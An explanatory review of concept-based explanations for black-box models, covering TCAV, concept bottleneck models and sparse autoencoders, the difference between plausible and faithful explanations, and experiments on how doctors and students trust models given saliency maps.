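# Concept-based explanations and expert trust in black-box models

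## What is a concept-based explanation, and what does it mean to trust a model because of one?

A concept-based explanation explains an AI model's output using properties that people in a field already name and use. For example, a dermatologist might read that a mole has "grey patterns", or a weather forecaster that a band of heavy rain belongs to a stationary front. The model works on pixels or raw measurements, so researchers have developed several methods for translating its numbers into these terms. Experts tend to find the resulting explanations persuasive, but whether they should depends on what the explanations establish about the model.

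*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that sorts magnified photographs of skin lesions into melanoma, which causes most skin-cancer deaths, and nevus, the ordinary mole. Suppose it labels one lesion "melanoma", and a dermatologist receives that output in three versions.

If the classifier gives her only a label, she can compare it with her own diagnosis, but if the two differ, she has no reasoning to examine. She can consider the classifier's balanced accuracy of 81% (the average of the shares of melanomas and of moles it labels correctly), but that figure measures its performance across many lesions, not whether it is right about this one.

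A saliency map would show her which parts of the photograph most influenced the output. If it highlighted the lower left of the lesion, she would know where to look but not what the classifier picked up there.

In the version with named features, the label comes with a short list, such as "grey patterns" and "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and an outline around each feature. Chanda and colleagues took these terms from established diagnostic criteria. The dermatologist can check the photograph for the listed features. The system follows a fixed rule and outputs "melanoma" when it detects at least two melanoma features. How the network detected "grey patterns" remains obscure. It may have responded to the grey or to something that usually accompanies it.

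### The terms

The classifier is a black-box model, meaning that its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018) gives two possible reasons for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The model may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as with deep neural networks, or its owner may keep it secret, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

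A concept is a property that people in a field name and use, such as "irregular border" or "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall). Concepts need not be visual. Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022), in *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, worked with patient records, whose raw inputs are vital signs, diagnoses and laboratory values. Their method explains a prediction of high mortality risk in terms of hypertension, obesity and fitness. They assert that clinicians trust a black-box model more when they get concept-based explanations, the belief behind much of this research.

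A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Most saliency maps are post hoc. A model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree, has a structure that people can read directly. Post hoc methods dominate in practice because they need no expert annotations and come ready-made in software libraries. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of explainable skin-cancer models in which 27 of 29 studies used post hoc methods.

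Rudin thinks post hoc explanation is a mistake wherever the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the cases, usually with no sign of which ones. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model produced them. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history and never use race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race could reproduce many of the model's predictions while giving a false account of how it made them.

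Her remedy is to use interpretable models instead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, share the worry but warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a component of language models. Many researchers had read its weights as a direct record of what mattered to the output, until several studies cast doubt on that reading. The same caution applies to the skin classifier, because its final rule can be inspected but the detectors that feed the rule are neural networks.

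Trust is a person's stated or felt willingness to depend on a model, and reliance is whether the person follows its output. The two can differ, since a doctor may rate a system highly but ignore it, or doubt it but follow it because the clinic is busy. Chanda and colleagues had clinicians rate their trust in each machine diagnosis from 1 to 10, and separately counted how often a clinician's diagnosis matched the machine's. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong. A match on a wrong diagnosis is only a rough sign of overreliance, because the clinician may have made the same error unaided.

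### What a saliency map leaves to the expert

When the map lights up the lower left of the lesion, the dermatologist looks closer, finds a patch of grey there, and concludes that the classifier based its decision on the grey. She may be right, but the map showed her only a location, and she supplied the reason herself. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap. If the marked region contains nothing of diagnostic interest, she has no idea what drove the output, and if it contains both a patch of grey and the end of a ruler, she cannot tell which one did. Rulers and surgical skin marks are well-known shortcuts, cues that predict the answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it.

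Rudin illustrates the gap with a photograph of a dog. The maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how well people can tell from saliency maps what a model relied on. They trained image classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, so that a network could learn from the object, the caption, or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate which they had used. Fifty crowd workers studied saliency maps and rated how important the object and the caption had been to the model. Their ratings correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

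Medical training may help experts interpret saliency maps better than crowd workers do, but it also gives them more to read into a map. Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, had two dermatologists compare saliency maps with three clinical signs of melanoma (asymmetry, irregular border, mixed colour) in 100 melanomas that a model had classified correctly. The ratings showed total or partial agreement in 93.6% of cases for the best technique, Grad-CAM, and 84.6% for the worst. These figures are high partly because of the scoring method. To grade asymmetry, the dermatologists divided the heatmap into quadrants and judged how much the quadrants differed. A lopsided hot spot over a lopsided lesion therefore counts as agreement about asymmetry, even though the network may not have computed asymmetry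 at all. Chanda and colleagues warn that the interpretability gap invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Later work has not solved the problem. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, pen annotations and scanner artefacts among the things heatmaps highlight. It warns of an "illusion of interpretability", particularly when a map fits clinical intuition.

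Concepts were proposed as a solution. Kim and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. The state of a model is a point in a space *E*ₘ, whose dimensions are pixel values and internal activations. People think in another space, *E*ₕ, whose dimensions are concepts. An interpretation is a function *g* : *E*ₘ → *E*ₕ. A saliency map is still in *E*ₘ, so the viewer has to translate it into concepts herself, whereas a concept method computes *g* for her. *Show and Tell* (2025) summarizes the difference as heatmaps that "show where" and concepts that "tell what", and presents a model that produces both.

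A medical example in the same work by Kim and colleagues shows how this can help. They examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, their method gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this type of aneurysm less weight at grade 1. A heatmap of the same retina would have marked some spots, and she would have had to guess what they meant.

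So the expert no longer has to invent the reason. She does have to take it on trust that the method computed *g* correctly.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation's plausibility is how well it fits what the expert already believes, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. The two are easy to confuse, and neither means that the model is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the prediction was correct or the explanation is faithful.

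An explanation can have either property without the other. The pneumonia and patient-information examples in the table build on *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. The other two examples are hypothetical.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | Pneumonia: a heatmap marks the cloudy part of the lung where a radiologist expects to see disease. Masking that part changes the output. | Melanoma: the explanation is "grey patterns". Removing the grey changes nothing; removing the ruler beside the lesion does. |
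| **Implausible** | Tumour detection: a heatmap marks patient information in the background of the scan, and the classifier really does use it to separate sick from healthy. | Pneumothorax: a heatmap marks the patient's shoulder. Masking the shoulder changes nothing. |

Jacovi and Goldberg write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Such explanations are easy to produce. A developer can train a separate text generator on explanations that people have written, and its output will read well, but nothing guarantees that it reflects the model's computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about large language models, which give coherent reasons for their answers that users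 may over-rely on even when the reasons are incorrect.

The patient-information cell looks bad to a radiologist but is probably the most useful of the four, because it exposes a defect in the classifier. In their framework, Lago and colleagues recommend assessing plausibility before faithfulness (which they call fidelity), because an explanation that disagrees with expert annotations may lack meaningful insight regardless of its connection to the model. But if a classifier uses background text, an explanation method could fail the plausibility test because it correctly shows that use. Elsewhere they advise evaluating the two properties independently, which seems the better rule.

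An expert can judge an explanation's plausibility directly, by comparing it with what she knows. Verdicts will therefore vary between experts, which is why *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls plausibility user-dependent and notes that user studies can assess it. To judge faithfulness, an expert would have to compare the explanation with the model's computation, which she cannot see. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to make this comparison would not need the explanation. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues wanted doctors to respond to chest X-ray explanations with all four combinations of plausibility and faithfulness. They had to supply a numerical faithfulness score with each picture, because the picture alone could not show how faithful the explanation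 was.

Testing whether users make better decisions with an explanation doesn't show whether it describes the model accurately either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the model when it highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions even though every explanation misdescribed the model.

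The remaining option is to test the model itself, and Lago and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. Researchers can scramble the model's learned parameters and see whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it didn't depend on what the model had learned. They can also delete the features that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Each test measures faithfulness only indirectly and rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, so the columns of the table are a simplification.

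Chanda and colleagues ran a deletion-type test on their skin classifier. They replaced the pixels that a saliency map had marked as important with random ones and measured how far the output score shifted. This gives evidence about whether the region mattered, but not about whether "grey patterns" correctly names what the network detected there.

They argue that users can verify familiar explanations, and in one sense the dermatologist can. She can see in the photograph that the lesion has grey patterns, and she knows from her training that grey patterns are a sign of melanoma. But if she trusts the classifier because its reasons look right, she does so without having checked whether its output depended on the grey patterns or how often it will be right about future patients.

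## How are explanations in human concepts produced, and what do they measure?

A dermatologist who reads "melanoma: grey patterns" will probably conclude that the classifier found grey patterns and chose its label because of them. Some methods for producing such explanations support that whole conclusion, but others support only part of it. A concept is decodable if someone can tell from the model's internal activations whether it is present. It is influential if changing the activations that represent it changes the output. It is used if the model relies on that representation to compute its output when nobody alters the activations.

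A concept can have one of these properties without the others. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do without error. The model divides a picture into patches and keeps a vector of activations for each patch at every layer. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape more than 90% of the time, but copying those activations into the model's processing of a picture with a different count (activation patching) did not change the output. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same kind of patch, but copying that patch's activations could change the answer from 1 to 2, so anyone relying on probes alone would have picked the wrong layers.

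A network can encode information that it does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence models encode linguistic properties that are unnecessary for their task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a parallel in the human brain, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorize it.

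A change in the output does not prove that the model uses the concept, either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), who edited a direction that mixed two components. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching along the mixed direction passed the concept's signal to the inactive component and changed the answer by a route the model had not been using. Conversely, if a model carries the same information along two paths, deleting one of them may not change the output even though the model was using it.

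### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues examined their retinopathy model with testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which works on a trained model without retraining it. The analyst collects pictures that show a concept and a set of random pictures for contrast. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures from an image search. The analyst runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear probe to tell the sets apart. The probe's decision boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to that surface and points to the side where the concept's examples lie.

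The probe's accuracy on new pictures shows how well the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that probes could detect colours throughout an image network but detected objects and people more accurately in later layers.

A concept vector represents whatever its example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three best matches were all pinstripes. If an analyst collects examples of grey-patterned lesions that also tend to be large, the vector will represent some mixture of grey patterning and large size.

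So far the concept is only decodable. To measure influence, the analyst takes the model's score for a class, say "melanoma", and computes its gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each activation rose slightly. The sensitivity *S* is the gradient multiplied by *v*, the rate of change for a small step in the concept's direction. Suppose the layer has only two activations. For one lesion the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), and the vector for "grey patterns" is (0.6, 0.8). Then

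*S* = 0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08.

*S* is positive, so a small step towards "grey patterns" would raise the melanoma score for this lesion. The analyst repeats the calculation for every melanoma in a collection. If *S* is positive for 70 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.70.

That score depends only on the sign of *S*, not its size. If *S* is 0.001 for the 70 positive lesions and −5 for the other 30, the score is still 0.70, even though a step towards the concept would lower the melanoma score considerably on average. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for size.

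The score also has to be compared with chance, because even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector. Gradients for members of the same class can point in similar directions, so a single random vector may score well above or below 0.5 by luck. Across many random vectors, the scores should average about 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test eliminated the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer of an image network. A concept that passes the test has a consistent effect, though the effect may be small.

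A high score that survives the test shows that the output is sensitive to a direction that separates the concept's examples from other pictures. This is weaker than the dermatologist's reading. *S* describes how the output would change if the lesion had slightly more of the concept, so it can be positive for a lesion with no grey in it. The TCAV score describes a class, so grey patterns may generally push this classifier towards "melanoma" without having done so for the lesion on her screen.

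There is some evidence that the scores track what a model relies on. In an experiment with captioned pictures, Kim and colleagues found that TCAV scores closely matched how much the networks actually depended on the object or the caption. But they controlled what was in the pictures, whereas concepts in medical data tend to occur together.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that never contained a certain artificial microscope-lens mark, so it could not have learned to rely on the mark. They then tested it on photographs in which the mark appeared on melanomas. As the correlation between mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance a linear probe assigned to the mark increased to 12% of the total across all the concepts and classes they measured. Scores from concept activation vectors stayed high throughout.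 The classifier's early layers encoded the mark because it was in the picture, but its later layers filtered it out. Their own method, which divides a layer's variation among all the concepts and the diagnosis together, attributed less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers.

*E-TCAV* (2026) reports that TCAV remains widely used, but that its scores for the same concept often disagree between layers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also found that scores depend on the layer. When it scored the concept "dog" against 1,000 image classes, the dog breeds stood out and most other classes scored near 0.5, as they should. Recent applications extend beyond photographs. In *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on rain mechanisms that experts had labelled.

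Much current work aims to make the score more stable. The usual remedy, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) sets out, is to average the scores from several random comparison sets. Collecting more examples also makes the vector more precise, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* why this may not be enough. When a concept has almost no influence, *S* is close to zero, and tiny fluctuations keep flipping its sign. They replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, in which each input contributes Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the contribution rises with *S*. With α = 10, the lesion with *S* = 0.08 contributes 0.79 instead of 1, and a lesion with *S* near zero contributes about a half. This should make borderline scores more reproducible, but it does not show whether the vector represents grey patterns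 or something that accompanies them.

### Concept bottleneck models

A probe reads activations that the model computes anyway, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) computes its output from the concept values themselves. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The network *g* turns an input *x*, such as a knee X-ray, into a short list of concept values ("bone spurs", "joint space narrowing"), and *f* computes the output *y*, here the severity of arthritis, from that list alone. The skin classifier of Chanda and colleagues has the same structure, with a counting rule as *f*.

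Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, engineers train *g* to predict the concepts from the images and separately train *f* to predict the label from the true concepts, as experts annotated them. Once the model is in service, *f* has to work with *g*'s imperfect predictions, which it never saw in training. Sequential training deals with this by training *g* first and then training *f* on its predictions. In joint training, engineers train both parts together to minimize

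error on the label + λ × error on the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. If λ is small, *g* can distort a concept whenever this helps with the label.

The bottleneck does not always make a model less accurate. Koh and colleagues used about 36,000 knee X-ray examples with ten concepts that radiologists had graded. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the root-mean-square error was 0.42 for the sequential and joint models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network. The joint model misclassified 20% of the birds and the other two bottleneck models 24%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

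What a doctor gains is the ability to correct a concept by hand. Take an invented skin model with two concepts, grey patterns (*c*₁) and irregular border (*c*₂), each either 0 or 1. Its second part computes

logit = 1.2*c*₁ + 0.8*c*₂ − 1.0

and converts the logit into a probability of melanoma, 1/(1 + *e*^(−logit)). For one lesion the model detects the irregular border but misses the grey, so *c*₁ = 0 and *c*₂ = 1. The logit is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45. The dermatologist sees grey patterns in the photograph and changes *c*₁ to 1. The logit rises to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73. She now knows exactly how much this concept matters to the output for this lesion, which no TCAV score could have told her.

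Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee X-rays by replacing the model's concept values with the radiologists' grades. Correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, as expected, since its second part had learned from true concepts. But in a joint model with a very small λ, the corrections made the output slightly worse, because its concept values had drifted away from the concepts they were named after and its second part handled the true values poorly.

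A strict bottleneck therefore guarantees that the model computes its output only from the listed values, which is more than TCAV can establish. Some designs lose this guarantee because they add a side channel around the bottleneck to gain accuracy. Even a strict bottleneck does not guarantee that the value labelled "grey patterns" responds to grey patterns. One can estimate whether it does from the accuracy of the concept predictions on new images, though Koh and colleagues warn that a skewed test set can make a model that learned a spurious correlation look accurate. They also point out that a correction changes the model's predicted value for a concept, not the patient, so it can improve a prediction even when the concept is a symptom rather than a cause, as swelling might be for arthritis.

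The main obstacle to using these models was that somebody had to label every training image for every concept. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes how many recent models avoid this. A large language model writes a list of concepts from the class names, and a model trained on images and text scores how well each image matches each concept. This takes far less labor, but the "expert vocabulary" may come from a language model that no expert has checked.

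Tapli and colleagues found a more basic defect in several influential designs. If *g* applies a matrix *W*₁ to the image's features and *f* applies a matrix *W*₂ to the result, the output is *W*₂*W*₁ times the features, which a single matrix could compute without a concept layer. When they replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, such a model still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class benchmark, and a list of terms from Roman law did just as well. The output is still computed from the listed values, as the definition requires, but the names attached to them are irrelevant. Adding a nonlinear step inside *g*, as they propose, makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. They also recommend routinely testing models with an irrelevant concept list, and there seems to be little reason to trust a bottleneck model that has not passed this test.

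Tapli and colleagues (2026) report that bottleneck models are often still less accurate than a simple classifier attached to the same image network, and they narrow the gap by training the bottleneck model to imitate that classifier. Smaller models with annotated concepts also remain in use. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built two for a pair of user studies, each with its own six concepts. For each model, they trained a separate probe for every concept on top of a fixed network, and a logistic regression that takes the six probe outputs as input. One model distinguished fraudulent emails from legitimate ones with 92.3% accuracy, and the other distinguished two species of sparrow with 81.4%. The probes resemble those in TCAV, except that here the model's prediction depends on their outputs.

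### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike TCAV and the bottleneck, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not start from a list of concepts. Researchers train it to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features", then try to work out what the features mean.

The usual motivation is that single activations are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain the underlying hypothesis: a network represents more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, with only a few active at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions. It turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *x* as the sum of the feature directions weighted by their strengths. The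 standard training objective is to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt vector, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by a penalty λ, which discourages using many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used this objective. Many later versions keep only the *k* strongest features and set the rest to zero.

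A small example shows the trade-off. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0), another has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are (2.2, 1.6). Using the first feature at strength 1 and the second at strength 2 rebuilds the activations exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. Using only the second feature, at strength 2.6, leaves an error of 0.64, for a loss of 0.90, so the two-feature description has the lower loss. With λ = 2, the loss is 6.00 for two features and 5.84 for one, so the one-feature description has the lower loss. The number of features researchers find in an activation therefore depends partly on the λ they chose.

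Nothing in this objective refers to human concepts. Training produces a numbered list of features, which can be very long. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of a small language model. People or other models have to name the features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to do this. They showed it 40 short passages in which a feature was active, with the relevant words marked, and it wrote a description. For a feature active on phrases such as "go back to" and "retreat", the description was about movement or change, often a return or reversal. Another language model then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

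The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the most strongly activating passages, the labels were concise but missed many weaker cases. When they sampled across the whole range, some labels became too broad to be meaningful. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI agent that proposes several explanations for each feature, designs tests to compare them, and revises them. This made the labels better at predicting activations.

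In science and medicine, researchers can also match features against existing records. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) found a feature in a forecasting model that tracked the tropical cyclones in a database of labelled storms. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with human annotations, then checked the matches on pairs of synthetic pictures that differed in only one attribute. Dictionaries of moderate size gave the most interpretable features, since larger ones could respond less reliably when that attribute changed.

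Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey covers 138 studies, treat a feature's label as a hypothesis. Fitting a few selected examples is weak evidence for the label. The evidence is stronger if the label predicts the feature's activity on new examples, and stronger still if tests also rule out close alternatives. For a feature named "grey patterns", this would mean testing the label on brown lesions with the same texture and on grey lesions without that texture. Passing these tests shows that the concept is decodable from the feature, but not that the model's output depends on the feature.

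To test whether a feature influences the model's output, researchers edit the feature and check how the output changes. An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so replacing them with its reconstruction would change the output even without an edit. Careful experiments therefore keep the original activations and add only the difference that the edit makes. When MacMillan and Ouellette did this with their cyclone feature, strengthening it produced stronger storms in the forecast and weakening it produced weaker ones. This is good evidence that the feature influences the forecast. To show that the model normally uses the feature, researchers would also have to rule out an artificial route of the kind that Makelov and colleagues found and trace what the feature affects later in the model.

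Edits can also correct a misreading of a probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true or false statement and broke the probe's direction down into SAE features. The features that aligned best with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. Checking when and how strongly features were active helped find better candidates, but only removing them and observing the effect could show which ones drove the behaviour.

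Enthusiasm for SAEs has declined. Korznikov and colleagues built versions in which either the feature directions or the patterns of activity stayed random, or close to random, throughout training. These versions scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on the usual tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The tests therefore do not appear to measure whether an SAE has discovered the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also tried four leading designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for 71% of the variation. An easily named feature is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that concept.

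SAEs may also be the wrong tool when the concept is known in advance. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a benchmark that tested methods for making a language model answer in a chosen language. Editing the activations along the difference between the average activations for two sets of texts scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using SAE features scored 42.3, although the two pipelines differed in other respects. *Position* (2025) recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. TCAV and bottleneck models are little help with that because both require someone to name the concept first.

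## Do experts judge a model by whether its explanation matches what they know?

Experts can directly judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful. In an experiment published in December 2023, Han and colleagues compared how an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness affect trust in a model, both among people who knew the subject and among people who did not.

### Doctors, students and butterflies

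Han and colleagues asked 22 doctors and 22 students from computer science courses to imagine that a company or a regulator had hired them to advise on image classifiers. Participants first classified each picture themselves. They then saw an explanation of a model's output and chose one of five answers, from "reject the model" (scored as −2) to "recommend the model" (+2). The researchers told them that each picture came with a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

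Each explanation consisted of a saliency map and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. The map highlighted either the region where an expert would look or a region with no bearing on the answer. The score is the fraction of many slightly altered versions of the picture on which a simple model built from the explanation gives the same or nearly the same output as the black-box model. A score of 0.95 means that the explanation almost always reproduces the model's behaviour on these versions, and a score of 0.05 means that it hardly ever does.

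Han and colleagues used fictional models. They drew the maps in a graphics program and assigned very high or very low scores so that they could vary plausibility and faithfulness independently.

The main task was to tell pneumonia from pneumothorax in chest X-rays, which doctors learn at medical school and computer science students do not. But the two groups differ in many ways besides medical knowledge, so a difference in their answers on this task alone would have been hard to interpret. Han and colleagues therefore included two butterfly tasks. In one, they taught only the students to tell male monarch butterflies from females (males have black spots on the hindwings and thinner veins), which made the students the experts and the doctors the laypeople. In the other, both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, so they should have behaved alike.

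On the X-rays, doctors trusted a model more if the map was plausible, meaning that it highlighted the relevant part of the lung. A plausible map raised their trust by 1.81 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.11 points when it was low. A high faithfulness score raised their trust by 0.82 points when the map was plausible and by 0.11 points when it was implausible, but neither increase was statistically significant. The students' trust barely changed with either property.

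The roles reversed with the male and female monarchs. Plausibility raised the students' trust by 1.50 points for faithful explanations and 1.05 for unfaithful ones, but had no significant effect on the doctors' trust. When both groups had learned the distinction, they followed plausibility and paid little attention to the score. The pattern seems to come from knowing something about the pictures, and a lesson in one visual distinction was enough to produce it without years of clinical training.

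The participants' accounts fit the numbers. One doctor described checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". A student said they had used the score for the lungs because a non-doctor had no way to tell whether the map was right.

### Which of these judgements were mistakes?

Han and colleagues conclude that experts have a bias. They argue that people should establish that an explanation is faithful before they consider whether it makes sense, and that laypeople "correctly focus on" faithfulness while experts do not. But if the faithfulness score measures what it is supposed to measure, some of the doctors' answers were right.

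If the map's faithfulness score is high and the map highlights something outside the lungs, the model really is relying on an irrelevant region, perhaps a shortcut, and a doctor should distrust it despite its 97% accuracy. If the score is low, the map is nearly useless as a description of the model, wherever it points, and she should judge the model by its accuracy instead. Her trust should therefore depend heavily on the map's plausibility if the map is faithful, and not at all if it is unfaithful.

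| Change in the explanation | What should happen to trust | Doctors, X-rays | Students, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible → plausible, both faithful | Large rise | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Implausible → plausible, both unfaithful | No change | +1.11 | 0.00 |
| Unfaithful → faithful, both plausible | Rise | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Unfaithful → faithful, both implausible | Fall | +0.11 | +0.09 |

The doctors' largest response, 1.81 points, was therefore justified. The 1.11-point response is troubling because they gave a model credit for a sensible-looking map that, according to the score beside it, did not describe the model. They did not ignore the score altogether, since plausibility counted for 0.7 points more when the explanation was faithful, but Han and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

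The claim about laypeople is weaker because it rests on one significant comparison out of four. In that comparison, doctors who had not learned to tell male monarchs from females trusted a model 0.80 points more when an implausible map had a high faithfulness score. Anyone who knew the butterflies should have trusted that model less, but the doctors could not have known this. Their response shows why a faithfulness score is of limited use to someone who can't judge the explanation being scored. On the X-rays, where the laypeople were students, neither comparison was significant.

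The paper also misprints its significance threshold. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests and corrected for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. Its asterisks for significance match the correct figure. At the printed threshold, the one significant result for laypeople (*p* = 0.00077) would not be significant, and neither would the doctors' response to plausible but unfaithful X-ray explanations (*p* = 0.00025).

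The test statistics for the doctors' two plausibility effects on X-rays, 5.78 and 4.50, are the same as those for one of the butterfly groups, even though that group's average effects were different (1.25 and 0.95). Someone probably copied one pair over the other. This may matter more than the earlier slip, because it leaves unclear how strong the evidence for the 1.11 is. The butterfly tasks give some reassurance, since in every group that had learned the distinction, plausibility raised trust in models with unfaithful explanations too, by 0.95 to 1.47 points.

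"Bias" may also be the wrong word for what the doctors did, because they had known for years what a pneumothorax looks like and had learned of the faithfulness score only a few minutes earlier. One wrote that the heatmap mattered more than any such statistic. Doctors who had used the score for a year and seen it reveal bad models might give it more weight.

Han and colleagues used saliency maps in their experiment, so applying the result to concept-based explanations is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. A named concept makes plausibility easier to judge than a coloured patch does, but it doesn't make faithfulness any easier to judge. Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists trusted a skin classifier more when its reasons overlapped with their own, but the study did not vary whether those reasons were faithful. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Han and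 colleagues directly, with maps or with concepts. Most related studies examine what happens when a model's answer, rather than its explanation, agrees with the expert's.

### Confirmation bias

The usual explanation for the experts' behaviour is confirmation bias. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a classic review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who found that the bias affects which evidence people look for, how they interpret ambiguous evidence and what they remember. It is stronger when people have committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, when its source seems credible and when they want a particular conclusion to be true. At least the first three conditions hold when a doctor who has already made a diagnosis looks at a vague heatmap from a respected system.

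Preferring advice that agrees with one's own view can be rational. A good radiologist is usually right, so a model that agrees with her is more likely to be right than one that doesn't. The preference becomes a bias when she gives agreement more weight than it deserves or stops checking because of it. Most experiments have trouble distinguishing the rational preference from the bias.

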